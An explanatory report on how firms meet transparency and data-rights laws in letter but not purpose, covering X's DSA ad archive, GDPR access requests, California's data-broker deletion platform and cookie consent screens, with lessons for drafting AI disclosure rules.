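# Malicious compliance with transparency mandates, and how to write AI disclosure rules that resist it

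## What malicious compliance means and which rules are at issue

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's 2022 law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to keep a public archive of the advertisements they show. X, formerly Twitter, opened such an archive, but every search took three minutes and twenty seconds, even when the result was an empty file. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) fining X traced the wait to the search tool, which released a report only after the user's browser had requested it 100 times at two-second intervals. When officials sent the 100 requests in quick succession, the same report arrived in 15 seconds.

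Malicious compliance means meeting the wording of a duty in a way that defeats its purpose. The term comes from the workplace, where it describes an employee who follows a bad order to the letter so that it fails. In disclosure law, the actor is an obligated firm, the company that has the legal duty. It acts through a mandated interface, which is any channel the law requires it to offer, such as a request form, consent screen, database feed, archive or published document. The firm can show that the channel exists, but outsiders get little out of it. Legislators have begun to impose disclosure duties on AI developers, who must publish accounts of their training data and of how they manage severe risks.

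Whether such conduct is lawful depends on how fully legislators specified the disclosure channel. X maintained throughout that it complied, but Article 39 of the DSA requires a "searchable and reliable tool", and the Commission found an infringement on that wording. X would have had a plausible defence if the DSA had required only that platforms publish an advertising archive. The "searchable and reliable" requirement is a design feature, a provision that legislators include to keep a mandated interface useful. Other design features include fixed formats, audits and penalties.

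In open refusal, unlike malicious compliance, a firm leaves the duty undone and often gives its reasons, so the breach is easy to see. Since January 2021, a US rule has required hospitals to publish the prices they negotiate with insurers. Houston Methodist, an eight-hospital system, left those prices out and told McGinty, Mathews and Evans (2021), in *Hospitals Hide Pricing Data From Search Results*, that listing them would be confusing and misleading. An honest error is a defect that nobody at the firm chose and that the firm fixes once it learns of it.

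Google and Meta ended political advertising in the EU when a new regulation on the transparency of such ads took effect in October 2025. Withdrawal is harder to classify, but it belongs in a separate category from malicious compliance, because improving an archive's search tool has no effect on a firm that no longer has to keep the archive. Ašmane and McNamee (2025), writing for EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that studies disinformation, instead count it as an example of "malicious semi-compliance", their phrase for platforms that keep up the appearance of complying while creating more work for regulators and campaign groups. They have grounds for complaint. Google also deleted its existing archive of European political ads, and a Hungarian group reportedly still pays to promote animated videos with political messages, for which Meta's archive gives no spending figures.

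The idea of malicious compliance is older than the phrase. Tax scholars speak of "creative compliance" when an arrangement satisfies the letter of a rule but avoids the effect the legislator intended. Sociologists of employment law use "symbolic compliance" for offices, policies and training that display a commitment to equal treatment while hiring and promotion stay the same. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the legal scholar Krawiec argued that US law reduced the liability of companies with "effective" internal compliance programmes, although courts and regulators could hardly tell a working programme from an imitation. Krawiec added that honest companies also lose, because they must buy the same expensive programmes to avoid harsh treatment. Stefania di Stefano and Suzanne Vergnolle took up the phrase "cosmetic compliance" in Verfassungsblog's *Hack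 the DSA* (2025), which came out of a workshop of 30 DSA specialists. They warned drafters that a rigid template, though a tempting remedy, can itself push firms towards generic reports.

### What the laws require

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets any person make an access request, a demand for the data a firm holds on them and an explanation of how the firm uses it. The firm must normally answer within a month, free of charge, and in a form that is concise, intelligible and easy to access. The rule on form is a usability requirement, a legal rule on how easy an interface must be to find and use. Other articles let the person demand correction or deletion.

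Cookie consent screens come from two EU laws. The ePrivacy Directive forbids websites from storing or reading cookies (small files that can track a visitor) on a person's device without consent, unless the service strictly needs them. The GDPR requires consent to be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. As adopted, neither text prescribes the screen's buttons or layout, which left room for dark patterns, interface designs that steer users away from their own choice or obstruct it.

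The DSA creates the most disclosure channels. For each moderation decision, a platform must submit a statement of reasons, which records what it removed or restricted and why, to the Commission's public Transparency Database. It must also publish periodic transparency reports with aggregate figures. In addition, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must keep each ad in their ad archive until a year after it last ran and let software query the archive through an application programming interface (API). Article 40 requires them to give researchers access to data that is already public on the platform. Since 29 October 2025, vetted researchers have also been able to apply for internal data, though legal, technical and organisational barriers remain, according to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025).

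Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train the models. Providers must use a template from the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules. The duty began on 2 August 2025, with a one-year grace period before the Office could enforce it. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks, and providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way.

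Two California laws took effect on 1 January 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the datasets behind their systems, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. SB 53 is aimed at the largest developers of frontier models, the models that take the most computing power to train. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit severe risks, and they must publish a report with each new frontier model. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A "high-level summary" is a much looser requirement than a "searchable and reliable tool", so a firm can meet its wording while disclosing much less.

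### Why intent is hard to prove

Outsiders can see an interface but not the memos and meetings that would reveal the motive behind it, and a defect looks much the same whether somebody planned it, tolerated it or never noticed it. In 2021 McGinty and colleagues used a program to check 3,190 web pages on which US hospitals disclosed their prices, and found that 164 of them, covering 307 hospitals, had a tag that keeps a page out of search engines. Chirag Shah, who studies how people use computers at the University of Washington, took the tag as a clear sign of intent, but developers often put it on unfinished pages, and some hospitals had only just finished theirs. Several hospital systems told the reporters they had left the tag there by mistake, another blamed its website vendor, and Penn Medicine said it wanted patients to reach more useful information first. Some of these explanations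 may well be true, but nobody could have determined which from the pages alone.

Written evidence sometimes surfaces. Reuters (2025) reviewed internal Meta documents about the Ad Library, the company's public archive of Facebook and Instagram ads. Staff had realised that Japanese regulators were searching the library as a simple test of how well Meta dealt with scams. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users typed to find fraudulent ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. Their stated aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". A Meta spokesperson replied that this is not misleading, because the company removes the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. Real scam ads did disappear, but Meta found them through the searches that regulators were likely to run, so those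 searches no longer gave a fair sample of the whole. Meta built the library voluntarily, so the episode is not malicious compliance in the strict sense. Documents this frank are rare, and an assessor who requires one before acting will seldom be able to act.

### Innocent explanations

Many bad interfaces have ordinary causes, and X cited most of them in its defence. It complained that the DSA never defines "searchable" or "multicriteria queries" and sets no limit on how long a report may take, and that the Commission had issued no guidelines. The Commission answered that the Act permits guidelines without requiring them, and that waiting for them would substantially delay enforcement. X still had a point, because the Commission itself had at first misread the article. It had held that users must be able to search the archive for commercial communications, the posts that users declare to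 be promotional, but it dropped that reading in the final decision. A firm could also misread the article in good faith. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found faults of formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight of the EU's largest social media platforms, including X, which is a reason to re-examine the rule.

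Cost also explains a good deal. A mandated interface earns nothing, so a firm may underfund it without meaning to obstruct. Akkanat-Öztürk observes in *Beyond Disclosure* that Meta and TikTok have developed structured, navigable transparency reports while smaller platforms tend to offer minimal and often inaccessible ones, as one would expect if money were the constraint. The argument was weaker for X, which said that keeping the content of each ad in the archive would take disproportionate storage and processing power. The Commission replied that X already stored the ads to show them.

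X said that near-instant reports would require expensive changes to its basic systems, might not work, and could introduce inaccuracies. The 15-second trial refuted this, since the faster reports contained no errors. The Commission also held that a firm must choose an architecture that makes compliance possible and cannot use its existing one as an excuse. That principle is harsh on a firm with old systems and a short deadline, and a drafter could reasonably respond by allowing more time to comply.

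Objections based on privacy, security and trade secrets are the hardest to dismiss, because the competing interest is often real. X argued that naming the individuals who pay for ads would violate their privacy, and that providing results as a downloadable file was safer against cyberattacks. The Commission replied that other EU rules already require ads to name the advertiser, and that legislators had protected people who see ads from exposure in the archive, but not people who place them. AI developers can make stronger arguments of this kind. A detailed list of training data would be useful to competitors, and a full account of how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities might help somebody evade the tests.

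### Four signs an assessor can observe

*The defect consistently favours the firm.* If defects were accidental, some should work against the firm. Ašmane and McNamee describe how Instagram users on Android who chose the feed without profiling could not reach direct messages from it, and how the app went back to the personalised feed each time it opened. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, sued, and the court found Meta in breach of the DSA. This sign is weak on its own because neglect produces the same pattern. A firm soon notices a bug that costs it money but may never notice one that harms only outsiders.

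*The same firm does a comparable task well.* Ašmane and McNamee (2026) cite a count by HateAid, an online-rights non-profit, which found that reporting a post on Meta's platforms takes 5 clicks as a breach of the terms of service and at least 15 as illegal content. The longer route is the one that can make the platform liable if it does nothing, and that obliges it to confirm receipt and tell the user what it decided. The DSA expects people who report illegal content to explain why it is illegal, which justifies an extra field or two but hardly ten more clicks.

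*The defect persists after notice.* This sign carries the most weight because a company that has been told about a defect can't plead ignorance. CheckFirst, a research company, told X in writing on 8 November 2023 that the archive's API did not work. The Commission raised the API again when it opened proceedings that December. X later said it had found and fixed a bug on 13 July 2024, but the API still failed when the Commission tried it on 6 February 2025. By contrast, after reporters called, hospital owners removed the search-blocking tag from pages covering 182 of the 307 hospitals. Their claim of an oversight is at least believable, although a firm that was hiding something would also stop after such a call.

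*Smaller firms manage to comply.* If a firm with fewer engineers and less money complies, neither cost nor difficulty can explain a larger firm's failure. Small AI developers, for instance, have outscored large ones on training data summaries. The reverse inference doesn't work. Akkanat-Öztürk finds that small platforms disclose less, but an assessor can't infer anything about big platforms' motives from that. Only the largest platforms must keep an advertising archive, so in that case an assessor has to compare a firm with its peers. The Mozilla Foundation and CheckFirst compared the archives and found that most returned results in seconds. X argued that other platforms had read the search requirement as narrowly as it had. The European Commission replied that a firm cannot excuse its own breach by pointing to someone else's. That is correct as law, but a fault shared by most of the industry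 is weaker evidence of motive than a fault found in only one firm.

### Rules that leave motive aside

Legislators can avoid most of this difficulty by penalising negligence as well as intent. The DSA allows fines for firms that infringe it "intentionally or negligently", and the Commission concluded that X had acted intentionally or at least negligently, so its finding does not depend on proof that somebody planned the 200 seconds. The fine for this and two other infringements was €120 million (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). X.AI Holdings, one of X's parent companies, has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision (EUR-Lex, 2026, *Action brought on 16 February 2026*).

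A rule about results can also work without a finding of negligence. Within weeks of the hospital story, US regulators said that nobody should block the mandatory price data from web searches, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS bans coding hospitals use to hide prices from web searches*. Hospitals then had to remove the blocking tag whether they had forgotten it was there or had used it to hide prices on purpose, and an inspector could check a page in a minute. But a ban on one tag doesn't stop hospitals from making prices hard to find in other ways. UPMC, a Pittsburgh system of 40 hospitals, had price lists as many as seven clicks from its home page.

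Taiwan's regulators went further with a different duty, the duty to verify advertisers' identities. Meta had asked for more time and then, Reuters found, failed to satisfy them, so they threatened to fine it $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline. Its systems then showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries, where no such rule applied.

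## Access and deletion requests

Every large website with European users has had to run a channel for access requests since the GDPR took effect in May 2018. The GDPR's other rights depend on the right of access, because people can hardly ask a firm to correct or delete data they don't know it holds. Six Uber drivers used this right to find out how the company's software matched them with passengers, set prices and handled ratings. They had to go to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which in 2023 ordered Uber to disclose specified data and explain some of its automated decisions (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). Few people would go to court over a data file, so most get only what the firm's own channel gives them.

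### Finding the channel

For *Access Your Data... If You Can* (2024), Löbel, Schäfer and colleagues tried to make access requests on popular websites in July and August 2023 and recorded their screens. They began with a ranking of the 500 most visited sites and dropped those that were unreachable, had no English version, offered no accounts or shared an account system with a site already on the list. Dropping five more that required a verified phone number left 166.

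Three researchers each opened an account on every site with invented personal details. They all searched in the same order: the account menu, the settings, the profile settings, every remaining settings page and finally the links at the foot of the page. Each marked the moments in the recordings that looked manipulative, and the three discussed every case until they agreed. They sorted the results using a list of 16 dark patterns from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. They found dark patterns on 113 sites, 68% of the sample, and counted 238 in total, including 11 on one site.

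Many services made it hard to find where to submit a request. Figma put the request button under its notification settings. Salesforce's privacy policy sent users to their account settings, which had no control for making a request. On DeviantArt, the "GDPR" menu item appeared only at an address given in the privacy policy, and it disappeared when the user clicked on any other setting. Tumblr showed two working buttons in the grey normally used for disabled buttons.

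The 68% counts every site with at least one dark pattern, however minor, so a privacy policy partly in the wrong language counts as much as a form that nobody can submit. The researchers also searched methodically from the front page, so they may have met some obstacles that a user arriving from a search engine would not. On the other hand, they looked only at desktop sites and did not answer confirmation emails, so they missed any obstacles that came later. Requests took longer on sites with more dark patterns, which suggests that the obstacles were real, though a long and irritating search may also have made the researchers more likely to see a dark pattern.

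Nearly every site offered a way to make a request, and only three of the 166 left all three researchers without enough information to do so. Open refusal was therefore rare, and the problems lay mainly in how firms had designed the request process. It is unclear whether these defects were deliberate. Löbel and colleagues concede that DeviantArt's disappearing menu item could be a programming error. They chose not to notify the firms, partly because they could not have verified the replies. That is understandable, but it means their data can't show which defects would have remained after a complaint.

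### Proving identity

A firm has to know who is making a request. Several research teams have shown that an impostor can use an access request to obtain somebody else's data, and a firm that sends data to the wrong person has caused a data breach. The GDPR therefore lets a firm ask for additional information when it has reasonable doubts about a requester's identity.

Some sites impose further identity checks on users who have already logged in, although the same sites accept a login as proof of identity for changing a password or making a purchase. Booking.com asked for a booking number, which shut out anyone who had an account but had never booked a room. SoundCloud's form rejected the researcher's email address as invalid, although it was registered with the account. Other forms asked for telephone numbers that the firms had no evident need for.

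Data brokers, firms that collect and sell information about people who never dealt with them, have a better excuse for demanding proof of identity because their subjects have no account to log in to. LocateSmarter, a broker based in Iowa, required Californians to enter the last four digits of their Social Security number before they could stop it from selling their data. The state's privacy regulator fined the company in August 2026 and ordered it to change its practices, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *California takes historic action against data brokers* (2026). The demand was out of proportion to the risk, because an impostor who stops a broker from selling a stranger's data does almost no harm, while one who obtains the stranger's file can do a great deal. A drafter can therefore require strict checks before a firm releases data and light ones before it deletes data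 or stops selling it.

### Waiting for an answer

A firm can extend the GDPR's one-month deadline by two more months for complex or numerous requests. In *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026), the privacy group noyb reviewed 121 access requests behind its own legal cases since 2018. Only 16.5% had received a satisfactory reply, while 53.7% had received an incomplete one and almost 30% had received none.

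noyb counted only requests connected with cases it had taken up, and people rarely bring it a case when a company has answered them properly. The 16.5% therefore can't serve as an estimate for access requests in general. noyb did limit the sample to two complaints per company, so a few bad firms can't account for the result. It also argues that people without lawyers, or the patience to send several reminders, would do worse. That may be true of the same companies, but it doesn't show that those companies are typical.

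The EDPB's coordinated review, published in January 2025, has the opposite weakness, because it relies mostly on what organisations reported about themselves, and a questionnaire is unlikely to uncover a greyed-out button. During 2024, 32 data protection authorities questioned organisations about how they handle access requests, and 1,185 replied. Two thirds of the authorities rated compliance between average and high, but they still found organisations that had no written procedure, read the exceptions too broadly, or demanded excessive proof of identity. Large organisations, and those with many requests, tended to do better. Nobody has yet sent real requests to a random sample of firms large enough to establish the rate of compliance. Earlier attempts were small. In 2022, one team had ten volunteers file four or five requests each, and it also got poor answers.

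Firms can also claim to have supplied data on time while making it hard to collect. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, gave users three days to download their file once it was ready and let them request it only once every 90 days, so anyone who missed the download window could be delayed by three months. Electronic Arts told users to check back after an hour, sent no notification when the file was ready, and kept it available for only 24 hours.

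### Reading the file

Responses to access requests are often hard to judge, because requesters seldom know what they should contain. To address this, Pöhn and Gruschka (2025), in *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, compared responses from different years. Using two people's real accounts, most of them opened between 2006 and 2015, they requested data from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and WhatsApp. They then compared the files from November 2023 with files from the same services in November 2018.

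Amazon's 2023 export contained 44 new files of old data, including orders from 2012 and viewing history from 2014. Amazon very probably had those records in 2018 and left them out of that year's export. Apple's later export likewise had new folders with data from as far back as 2011. This is a cross-check, which compares two disclosures, or a disclosure and an outside observation, that should agree. It needs no access to the firm's systems. In Amazon's case it exposed an omission that neither export would have revealed alone, but only after five years.

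A quicker check is to compare the file with the firm's own privacy policy. Microsoft's policy runs to about 44,000 words and lists searches, voice data, location and contacts among the things the company collects. Only one of the two users got a file from Microsoft, partly because authentication codes sent by email never arrived. That file listed apps and dates of use, but nothing about the account or email. The user would have had to ask separately for data from Skype, OneDrive, Microsoft 365 and Teams. WhatsApp's policy mentions battery level and signal strength, which its file also lacked. Such gaps are weaker evidence than Amazon's 44 files, because a policy covers what a firm may collect from anybody, and a given user may have produced none of the missing data.

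Too much data can also make an export hard to use. One Amazon export had 15,906 files in 212 folders and no start page. Apple nested its folders up to five levels deep and used formats that suit software but are hard for people to read. Google's export was far smaller, at about 100 files excluding stored documents and videos, yet it had a start page that sorted the files into some 50 categories and described each one. Default settings, by contrast, can leave out data. Löbel and colleagues found that Facebook preselected a short period for the export and Google preselected only some of the data categories. A user who accepted the defaults would not have known that anything was missing.

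Pöhn and Gruschka found that none of the seven services met every requirement they tested, though they judged the process satisfactory at nearly all of them. The study covered only two users, one of whom blocks scripts and uses non-standard operating systems, which may have reduced the amount of data. This limits how far the details generalise, but it doesn't affect the finding on Amazon and Apple, because a record dated 2012 is old regardless of the user.

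### The firms' complaint and the Digital Omnibus

Companies complain that access requests take up time and that some requesters aren't interested in data protection. A typical case is a dismissed employee who asks for everything the employer holds, to find evidence for a claim or win a larger settlement. Under current law, that motive is mostly irrelevant. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a patient could demand a free first copy of dental records even though the purpose was a possible malpractice claim. A firm may refuse or charge only if it can show that a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

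The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would also let a firm refuse a request, or charge for it, when a person abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A legal commentary on Mondaq calls the practical impact speculative, because the firm would still have to show that the request was unfounded or excessive. But a new recital, part of the explanatory text that guides interpretation, would lower the standard of proof to a "reasonable level". EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, expects firms to use the change to refuse, delay or charge for requests.

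Two researchers at the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec, tested the proposal on four workplace cases that workers or regulators had won under the current rules, including the one against Uber. Turki reports that they concluded similar outcomes would become harder to reach, because workers might have to word their requests more precisely, contest refusals or hire a lawyer. A trade union institute has an interest in that conclusion, and nobody knows how courts would read the new wording. The mechanism is still plausible, because if a right depends on the user's purpose, the firm is the first to judge what that purpose was. The Uber drivers wanted both to know what the company did with their data and to get better terms, and a firm could have cited the second reason to refuse.

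The workload argument is weaker than it looks. In a noyb survey of data protection officers, the staff whom many organisations must appoint to oversee compliance, over 70% said that the rights of individuals, access in particular, create no significant workload. noyb campaigns against the Omnibus, and data protection officers may view the GDPR more favourably than the colleagues who have to search the mailboxes, but they work inside the firms and would see it if requests were overwhelming them. Firms also create much of the work themselves. Of the 265 request mechanisms that Löbel and colleagues recorded, 24% were an email address, 26% were a form, and only 3% were a button that delivered the data at once, so staff probably answer many requests by hand.

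As of early December 2026 the present rules still apply. EU governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The European Parliament should settle its position in February 2027. The three institutions can begin to negotiate a final text only after that, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The heads of government had called for agreement before the end of 2026, which this timetable rules out. Turki, writing four weeks after the governments' vote, treats the limit on access as a proposal still under consideration. Rule drafters worried about abuse could more simply cap how often one person may ask, since both firms and regulators can count requests.

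### What the deadline, the duty to help and the download button achieved

The one-month deadline is useful because anyone can check whether a firm has met it. It penalizes silence, at least in principle, but a firm can meet it with an incomplete reply, and incomplete replies were the largest group in noyb's cases. It also does not cover what happens after the firm has prepared the file. A drafter can close that gap by requiring firms to notify the requester and keep the file available for a minimum time, which would have ended the practices at Epic Games and Electronic Arts.

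Article 12(2) of the GDPR obliges firms to "facilitate" the exercise of people's rights. Legislators kept the wording general so that it would outlast specific technologies. In principle it covers every trap that Löbel and colleagues found, but a regulator has to argue each one separately, and the researchers declined to call any single site unlawful. California's case against LocateSmarter shows how much easier a specific prohibition is to enforce, since the regulator only had to check which fields the form required. A general duty is worth keeping for tricks that nobody has thought of yet. But five years after it took effect, Article 12(2) alone had evidently not stopped two thirds of these popular sites from putting at least one obstacle in the way of requests.

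Self-service downloads remove two obstacles, because the user has already logged in and no employee has to act. They also answer the complaint about workload. But they can't ensure that the file is complete, since the firm decides what goes into it, as Amazon's 2018 file showed. A rule that requires a download button should also require the firm to list the categories of data it holds on that user and mark which ones the export leaves out. The user could then check the file against the list without waiting five years.

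### A channel run by the state

Until 2026, Californians who wanted data brokers to delete their information had to find and fill in a separate form for each broker. At five minutes a form, 600 brokers would take 50 hours. In 2025, reporters discovered that 35 brokers had added code that kept their deletion pages out of Google's results (Jackson, 2026, *California's Privacy Delete Button*). Some American hospitals had used the same method to hide their price files. The brokers' forms may have worked perfectly well, but people would have had to know where to look for them.

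A regulator can ban the code and then each new trick that follows, but California instead stopped letting brokers design the way people submit requests. Under its Delete Act of 2023, the state runs the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), where a resident makes one request that applies to every registered broker. It opened on 1 January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August. Browser signals that refuse tracking on every site at once use a similar idea.

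*DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), from the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, explains how the platform handles deletion requests. Users enter details such as a phone number and email address, which the platform immediately turns into scrambled codes by hashing. Each broker downloads the list of codes, puts its own records into the same standard format, hashes them the same way and looks for matches. If it finds one, it must delete everything it holds on that person, apart from exempt data such as public records. It must repeat this every 45 days, so that it also deletes any record it buys again later. The broker reports each request as deleted, exempt, opted out of sale, or not found. "Opted out" means that several people share the same details, so the broker keeps the data but may no longer sell it.

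By early October more than 550,000 people had signed up, up from 325,000 in July. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports that 99% of them had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100. CalPrivacy describes these as results from the first three months, but brokers had been processing requests for just over nine weeks, and a status can take 90 days to appear, so the final figures may well be higher. Even now, it is hard to imagine any Californian matching 100 deletions by filling in forms.

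However, the figures come from the brokers' own reports, which a broker bent on malicious compliance would now exploit. Two entries that differ by a single character produce different codes, so a broker that standardises its records carelessly will find fewer matches and can truthfully report "record not found". The user sees the same status if the broker never had a file. Users can make a match more likely by adding optional identifiers for a phone, television or car. In July a third of requests contained at least one, according to CalPrivacy's slides for its board (2026), and 13% of user comments concerned those identifiers. Another 19% concerned the verification process. A state-run channel still has an identity step, and DROP asks people to enter some details twice because it does not keep what they submit to prove that they live in California.

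CalPrivacy's draft rules would require an independent audit of each broker every three years, including tests of the deletion system and interviews with the staff who run it, IAPP reports. A broker could miss matches for a long time between audits, but the agency has also promised to review outcomes from the first 90 days, according to Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026). Brokers pay for the platform through an annual fee, which will rise by $3,500 to $9,500 next year. The fee gives some brokers a reason not to register, and unregistered brokers receive no requests. The agency has fined several brokers for late or missing registration, including a Virginia company that paid $36,400 and agreed to honour DROP requests, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*.

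A state-run interface is the strongest design feature against request channels that are hidden or exhausting to use, because the firm no longer controls the part the public sees. It suits duties where many firms receive similar requests and a register can list all the firms. It suits deletion better than access, because to handle access requests the state would have to send people's files back through its own system, or at least check identity strictly enough for hundreds of firms to rely on it. A breach of that system would be far worse than a breach of a platform that stores only hashes. Californians who use DROP can learn that a broker deleted their record, but not what was in it.

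### How to test a firm's channel

An assessor can run the following test without any power to inspect the firm. It takes about four months, most of it waiting.

1. Look for the channel twice, once through a search engine and once from the firm's front page after logging in. Record the screen, and count the clicks and minutes. Do the same for opening an account, which shows how easy the firm can make a form when it wants people to finish it. Check the page's code for a tag that blocks search engines.
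2. List everything the form demands as proof of identity, and compare it with what the firm required to open the account or change its password.
3. Use accounts with at least a year of ordinary activity. Those of Löbel and colleagues were often minutes old, which was enough to test the route but would have been useless for testing the answer. Keep a diary of some searches, purchases and changes of address, so that there is something to look for.
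4. Send the requests as a private person would, without mentioning a regulator or a lawyer. Note when each reply arrives, whether the firm announces it and how long the file stays available.
5. Cross-check the file against the diary, the categories in the privacy policy and any earlier export. Old records that appear only in the newer file show that the earlier one was incomplete.
6. Report the defects to the firm in writing, wait two months and repeat the steps that failed. An innocent firm will usually have mended at least the cheap ones.
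7. For deletion, have volunteers first confirm that the broker sells a record on them. Send the request, wait for the status to appear, and try to buy the record again. If the broker still sells it after reporting "deleted" or "not found", the status was wrong, whatever the reason.

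## Cookie consent screens

Unlike a data broker, which can hide its deletion form, a website that wants to track European visitors has to show them a consent screen because it needs their permission. The firm can still design the screen to get more people to accept. Consent screens are easy to copy, alter and test on volunteers, so researchers know roughly how many extra acceptances each trick produces.

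### What a valid screen needs

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) sets out what EU law's definition of consent requires of a cookie consent screen. The visitor must take a clear step, such as clicking a button, so scrolling on or closing the notice does not count. The site must ask before it sets any cookie that needs consent, let the visitor accept or refuse each purpose separately, and name the organisations that will receive the data. Refusing must take no more effort than accepting. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a pre-ticked box is not consent.

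A firm can put all of these parts on a screen and still steer the visitor's answer. It can put the refusal button on a second page, behind a link such as "more options". It can show "accept all" in a bright colour and the refusal in grey, or mention only the benefits of cookies. It can ask again on every visit until the visitor accepts. It can also record a refusal and track the visitor anyway.

In September 2019 Nouwens and colleagues used a program to visit the 10,000 most popular sites in the UK, and it could read the consent screens on 680 of them. All 680 used one of five leading consent management platforms, the third-party software that displays the screen and stores the answer. Half had no "reject all" button, and rejecting took as few clicks as accepting on only 12.6%. More than half ticked optional purposes or recipients in advance, and a third treated actions such as scrolling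 or simply visiting the site as consent. Only 11.8% of the sites met three minimal conditions: consent required an explicit act, refusing was as easy as accepting, and no boxes were pre-ticked.

Pass rates differed widely between software vendors. QuantCast's screens passed in 26.2% of cases and Crownpeak's in none. A regulator might therefore achieve more by correcting five vendors' templates than by writing to hundreds of sites.

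### How much the design changes the answer

In the second half of their study, Nouwens and colleagues recruited 40 people in the United States, most of them students, and had them install a browser extension that showed them eight versions of a consent screen as they browsed normally. Removing the refusal button from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. In 93 per cent of interactions, participants did not go past the first page.

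Forty people is a small sample, and another team's test on 228 British users found no significant effect. According to *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024), CNIL, the French data protection authority, wanted firmer evidence for its own cases. It turned to the French government's public transformation agency, which published the full results (DITP, 2023). The agency asked 4,026 adults to look up product details on three shopping sites it had built, without telling them that the study was about cookies. Each participant saw one of six screens, assigned at random, on the first two sites and a neutral screen on the third.

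The most realistic test is *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025). It used a browser extension to replace the consent screens that American volunteers saw during a week of browsing. The extension then applied the volunteers' choices on the real sites where possible.

| Change to the screen | Experiment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal button moved off the first page | Nouwens and colleagues | Acceptance up 22–23 points |
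| Refusal button moved off the first page | DITP | Refusals down from 17% to 4% |
| Refusal button moved off the first page | Farronato and colleagues | Refusals down 17.8 points on assigned sites, 9.4 in ordinary browsing |
| "Accept all" highlighted | DITP | None |
| "Accept all" placed first | Farronato and colleagues | Acceptance up by at most 3.8 points |
| Purposes or recipients listed on the first page | Nouwens and colleagues | Acceptance down 8–20 points |
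| "Refuse all" highlighted | DITP | Refusals doubled |
| Warning that cookies track the visitor | DITP | Refusals nearly tripled |

The French figures count the few people who customised their choices as refusing. The extra click reduced refusals in all three experiments, though least when people were browsing for their own purposes. Colour and order had little effect. DITP's explanation is that people already accept by reflex, so a brighter button adds nothing. Half of those who accepted gave habit as a reason. An inspector with limited time should therefore count clicks before assessing colours.

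In the French experiment, the effect also carried over between sites. People who had met the extra click on the first two sites were more likely to accept on the third, where the screen was neutral. People thus bring habits learned on other firms' sites to a site with a neutral screen, so a regulator who fixes the screens one site at a time will see less change than the experiments predict.

### The French rule: refusing as easy as accepting

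CNIL's 2020 guidelines require refusing cookies to involve "the same degree of simplicity" as accepting them. The accompanying recommendation (CNIL, 2020) advised sites to put a "refuse all" button next to "accept all" and to remember a refusal for some time, as they already remembered an acceptance. The recommendation is not binding, so sites may comply in other ways. However, binding published decisions settled that the first page must offer a way to refuse.

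CNIL has ordered about sixty companies to change their screens since May 2021, according to CNIL's *Order to comply*. In January 2022 it announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because users could accept cookies with one click but refusing them took more effort. Both companies had three months to fix their screens, according to ITPro's *Google, Facebook fined €210 million*. CNIL could act alone because cookie cases fall under the ePrivacy Directive, which any national authority can enforce. Under the GDPR, it would have had to leave cases against companies with their EU headquarters in Ireland to the Irish regulator.

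The French rule is unusually strong as a usability requirement because it compares refusing cookies with the firm's own "accept" button. A duty to make refusing "easy" would invite disputes about what is easy enough. The "accept" button shows how easy the firm can make a choice when it wants people to choose it, so the firm cannot use cost or technical difficulty as an excuse. Anyone can check the result by counting clicks. But the method works only where there are two actions to compare and the firm favours one of them. Most disclosure duties have no such pair, because a firm that publishes a report has no opposite document to compare it with.

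Polls suggest that French people have become more likely to refuse cookies. In an Ifop (2020) poll, 22% of respondents said they usually refused them. *EU privacy rules spur platforms' behavior changes on cookies, CNIL official says* (Newman, 2026) reports that another pollster put the figure at 37% in December 2024. Bertrand du Marais, a CNIL commissioner, told Newman that the share who refuse or manage cookies had roughly doubled, to about 40%, with a sharp change around the time of the recommendation and the first sanctions. The timing is consistent with the recommendation and sanctions having had an effect, but these figures are self-reported, and DITP's participants refused only 17% of the time on a neutral screen in 2022. Refusals have probably risen, but the size of the increase is doubtful.

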